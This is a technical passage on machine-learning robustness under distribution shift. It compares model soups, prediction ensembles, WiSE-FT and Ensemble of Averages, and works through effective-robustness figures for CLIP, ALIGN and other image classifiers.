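The uniform soup, which averages weights, can be compared most cleanly with the average of all predictions, because both use the same 72 CLIP models. Averaging predictions was 1.2 points more accurate on ImageNet but 0.7 points less accurate under shift. With ViT-G, the greedy soup and the greedy ensemble had practically the same ImageNet accuracy, but the soup was significantly more accurate on four of the five shifts.

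For two models, Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation for the difference in loss between a soup and an average of raw scores:

$$L_{\text{soup}}-L_{\text{ens}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2L_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{Var}[\Delta f(x)]\right).$$

Here Δ*f* is the difference between the two models' scores, the variance is taken over the classes, weighted by the soup's probabilities, and β is a scaling factor for calibration. The first term favours the soup if the loss curves upwards between the two models. The second always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the models give similar scores or the soup is very confident. Models are usually less confident under shift, which makes the second term larger. If the approximation holds under shift, the soup's advantage must come from a more strongly curved loss.

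Model soups don't improve calibration the way ensembles do, and their gains were smaller for a network pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet than for CLIP and ALIGN. High learning rates can also move models so far apart that merging them fails.

*Ensemble of Averages* (2021) combines both kinds of averaging. It keeps a running average of the weights during each training run, and then averages the outputs of the resulting models. If θ̄ᵢ is the average of the weights over the steps of run *i*, the prediction is

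$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}f(x,\bar\theta_i).$$

The paper tested a ResNet-50 on PACS and Terra Incognita, where the test images come from an unseen style or camera site. Without weight averaging, accuracy on the unseen images fluctuated during training, so validation accuracy on images from the training styles or sites was a poor guide to when to stop. Averaging the weights reduced these fluctuations, which makes it easier to choose a good model, but a steadier model can still lie on the trend.

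### Where the extra robustness comes from

The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 makes it possible to calculate the effective robustness of the WiSE-FT models, in points:

| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | +5.8 | −0.1 | +1.8 |
| ALIGN | +5.7 | +0.4 | +2.2 |
| ViT-H | +5.7 | +1.8 | +3.0 |
| BASIC-L | +4.5 | +1.1 | +2.4 |

The effective robustness of every mix lies between those of its two members. The same is true when predictions are averaged. The EfficientNet-B6 has an effective robustness of +0.4, and its equal mix with zero-shot CLIP has +1.8. The line describes models with ImageNet accuracies up to about 83%, so most of these figures rely on extending it slightly. Extended to the EfficientNet-L2 at 88.3%, it gives +1.0, close to the +1.1 that Taori and colleagues reported.

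On this shift, averaging transfers part of the zero-shot model's robustness to a much more accurate model but doesn't add to it. This is consistent with the finding that ensembles of standard models stay on the trend, since they have no robust member. It also agrees with the result of Nguyen and colleagues, whose ensemble of two CLIP models trained on different data fell between its members' trends.

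Even choosing between two models at random can give an intermediate effective robustness. Picking one of the two CLIP models at random for each image would score 81.4% on ImageNet and about 73.7% on ImageNetV2, an effective robustness of +3.1. The merged model produced by WiSE-FT has a lower effective robustness, +1.8, and its advantage is that it is over five points more accurate on both tests.

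Sometimes an ensemble's higher in-distribution accuracy accounts for its whole gain under shift. A CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored 98.6% on CIFAR-10 and 95.9% on CIFAR-10.1, and mixing it equally with the zero-shot model raised these scores to 99.3% and 97.6%. Given the two CIFAR-10 scores, the trend line from Andreassen and colleagues predicts 95.5% and 97.5% on CIFAR-10.1. The measured scores differ from these predictions by no more than the noise of a small test set.

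Other evidence points to the pre-training data. Wortsman and colleagues cite a study by Mustafa and colleagues that compared an ensemble of 15 networks trained on one dataset with an ensemble of similar size whose networks were pre-trained on different datasets. The second ensemble was 0.8 to 1.6 points better on four natural shifts.

Model soups are the best candidate for an exception because every member has already been fine-tuned. They are not an exception on ImageNetV2, where effective robustness is +0.4 for the best single ViT-G model, +0.5 for the greedy soup and +0.4 for the greedy ensemble. But on the other four shifts, the soup beat an ensemble with the same ImageNet accuracy, so ImageNet accuracy can't explain its advantage there.

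The advantage could still come from pre-training. Each fine-tuned model has moved away from the shared starting point in a somewhat different direction, and averaging partly cancels these movements. If 14 models had each moved the same distance in mutually perpendicular directions, their average would be 1/√14, or 27%, of that distance from the start. A soup would then resemble a WiSE-FT model with a small α. In line with this, Wortsman and colleagues found that merging two models helped more when the angle between their movements was larger.

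The CLIP soups are harder to interpret because their members differ so much under shift. The second-best single model was only half a point behind the best on ImageNet but four points behind on the five shifts. Some fine-tuning settings preserve far more of CLIP's robustness than others. In the WiSE-FT experiments, raising the learning rate from a very low value to a moderate one improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8 points. The uniform soup includes all 72 models, so part of its lead over the best single model may come from gently fine-tuned members that kept more of CLIP's robustness.

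A robust member can be useful even if it is inaccurate on both tests. In classifying land use from satellite images, zero-shot CLIP scored 28.0% on the ordinary test and 23.8% in its worst region under shift. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 73.3% and 46.0%, and an equal mix of the two models scored 73.0% and 49.5%. The mix gained 3.5 points over the fine-tuned model under shift with no gain in ordinary accuracy, which looks like effective robustness from averaging. Whether that robustness came from the zero-shot model depends on the slope of the trend line. With a slope of 1 in logits, a standard model at 28.0% on the ordinary test would score only about 11% in its worst region, so zero-shot CLIP would be far above the line. With a slope of 0.5, zero-shot CLIP would be almost exactly on the line, and the extra robustness would have to come from the averaging.
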